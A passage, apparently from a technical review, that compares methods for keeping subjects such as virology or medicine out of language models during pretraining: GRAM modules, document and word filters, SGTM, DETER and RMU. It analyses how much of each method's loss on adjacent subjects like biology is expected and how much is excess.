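*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each restricted subject, which engineers can switch on or off for different users. In tests on models with 800 million parameters, the restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One GRAM training run gave results close to those of five separately filtered models. When half of the training data had no labels, the GRAM model performed on the forgotten subjects like a model trained with 60% of the original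 compute, compared with 85% for filtering. Roland and colleagues report that the missing labels weakened removal far less with GRAM than with filtering.

As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the retained ones, and GRAM followed the same trend. This is encouraging for selective removal at scale, but Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above. They also combine general web text, code and scientific papers into a single figure, which might not reveal a serious loss in ordinary biology, just as an MMLU average might not. They note that there may be no method that can separate capabilities that overlap substantially.

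### How much adjacent loss should one expect?

A model that has never read any biology will probably be worse at medicine, and this isn't a defect in the method that kept biology out. With a filtered model as the reference, the increase in loss on an adjacent subject splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{method}}-L_{\text{original}}=\underbrace{(L_{\text{filtered}}-L_{\text{original}})}_{\text{expected}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{method}}-L_{\text{filtered}})}_{\text{excess}}.$$

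Compute penalties can also be split into an expected part and an excess. On Wikipedia, the narrow filter has a 7% penalty on adjacent subjects, which is the expected part. SGTM has a 38% penalty, so its excess is 31 points. Shilov and colleagues also expect removing biology to cause some loss on adjacent subjects, and think the loss would be larger with a perfect filter.

The filtered model's 7% penalty is probably too low a reference for SGTM, because that model trained on more non-biology text in place of the biology that was removed. Its general knowledge improved by the equivalent of 10% more compute. If adjacent subjects gained as much, the penalty without the extra text would be about 15%, since 0.93 divided by 1.10 is roughly 0.85. With 7% and 15% as the bounds, roughly 23 to 31 of SGTM's 38 points are excess. However, removing 3.7% of the tokens allows only about 4% more training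 on the rest, so something else, perhaps error in the fitted curves, must account for part of the 10% gain.

The broad filter's 67% penalty comes instead from where the developer drew the line. The filter also removed the adjacent articles from the training data, so the model's losses are expected.

#### The answer depends on the reference

Results with larger models show how much the split can change. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again treated medicine as the target and biology as the adjacent subject. They filtered out the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and then tried to suppress medicine further. Their method, also called DETER, interrupts ordinary training every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They compared it with RMU, applied after training to a filtered model, and with Rathi and Radford's filter for single words.

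The table shows their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first two columns give the increase in loss on the correct answers to test questions, relative to an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers a filtered or suppressed model must train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
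|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Word filter | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filter, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filter with DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Measured against the document-filtered model, 0.44 of RMU's biology loss is expected and the remaining 0.69, or 61%, is excess. DETER's excess is 0.15. But the word-filtered model, which never learned from the words its classifier marked as medical in any document, lost 1.01 on biology without any unlearning. Against that reference, RMU's excess falls to 0.12, or 11% of its biology loss, and DETER's biology loss is smaller than expected.

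The document filter is the better reference for a data-level request, which names particular texts. The word filter is a closer, though imperfect, reference for a knowledge-level request because it also removes medical facts from documents about other subjects. Its classifier makes mistakes and will hide some ordinary biology words, so part of the 1.01 comes from labelling errors. The document filter has a similar problem. Glarou and Jaggi treated only the top-scoring 5% of the text as clearly medical but removed 20%, so the expected loss of 0.44 already includes the effect of a broad boundary.

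These figures are also consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that word filtering harms biology less. They compared filters that removed equal amounts of medicine, whereas here the word filter raised the medical loss more than twice as much as the document filter did. For each point of increase in medical loss, the two filters harmed biology about equally.

DETER's small excess is less certain than RMU's larger one. At 113 million parameters, DETER raised biology loss by 1.01, while the document filter raised it by 0.49, so more than half of DETER's damage was excess. The excess shrank in larger models, but Glarou and Jaggi also used gentler suppression at the largest size, which probably explains some of the improvement there.

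The same comparison could show how much of RMU's damage to virology on WMDP is excess. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models and suggest using them to study unlearning. A researcher could run RMU on the unfiltered model and compare its virology score with the filtered model's. This would probably understate the excess, because more than half of the text the filter flagged was harmless, and some of that text must have been ordinary virology.
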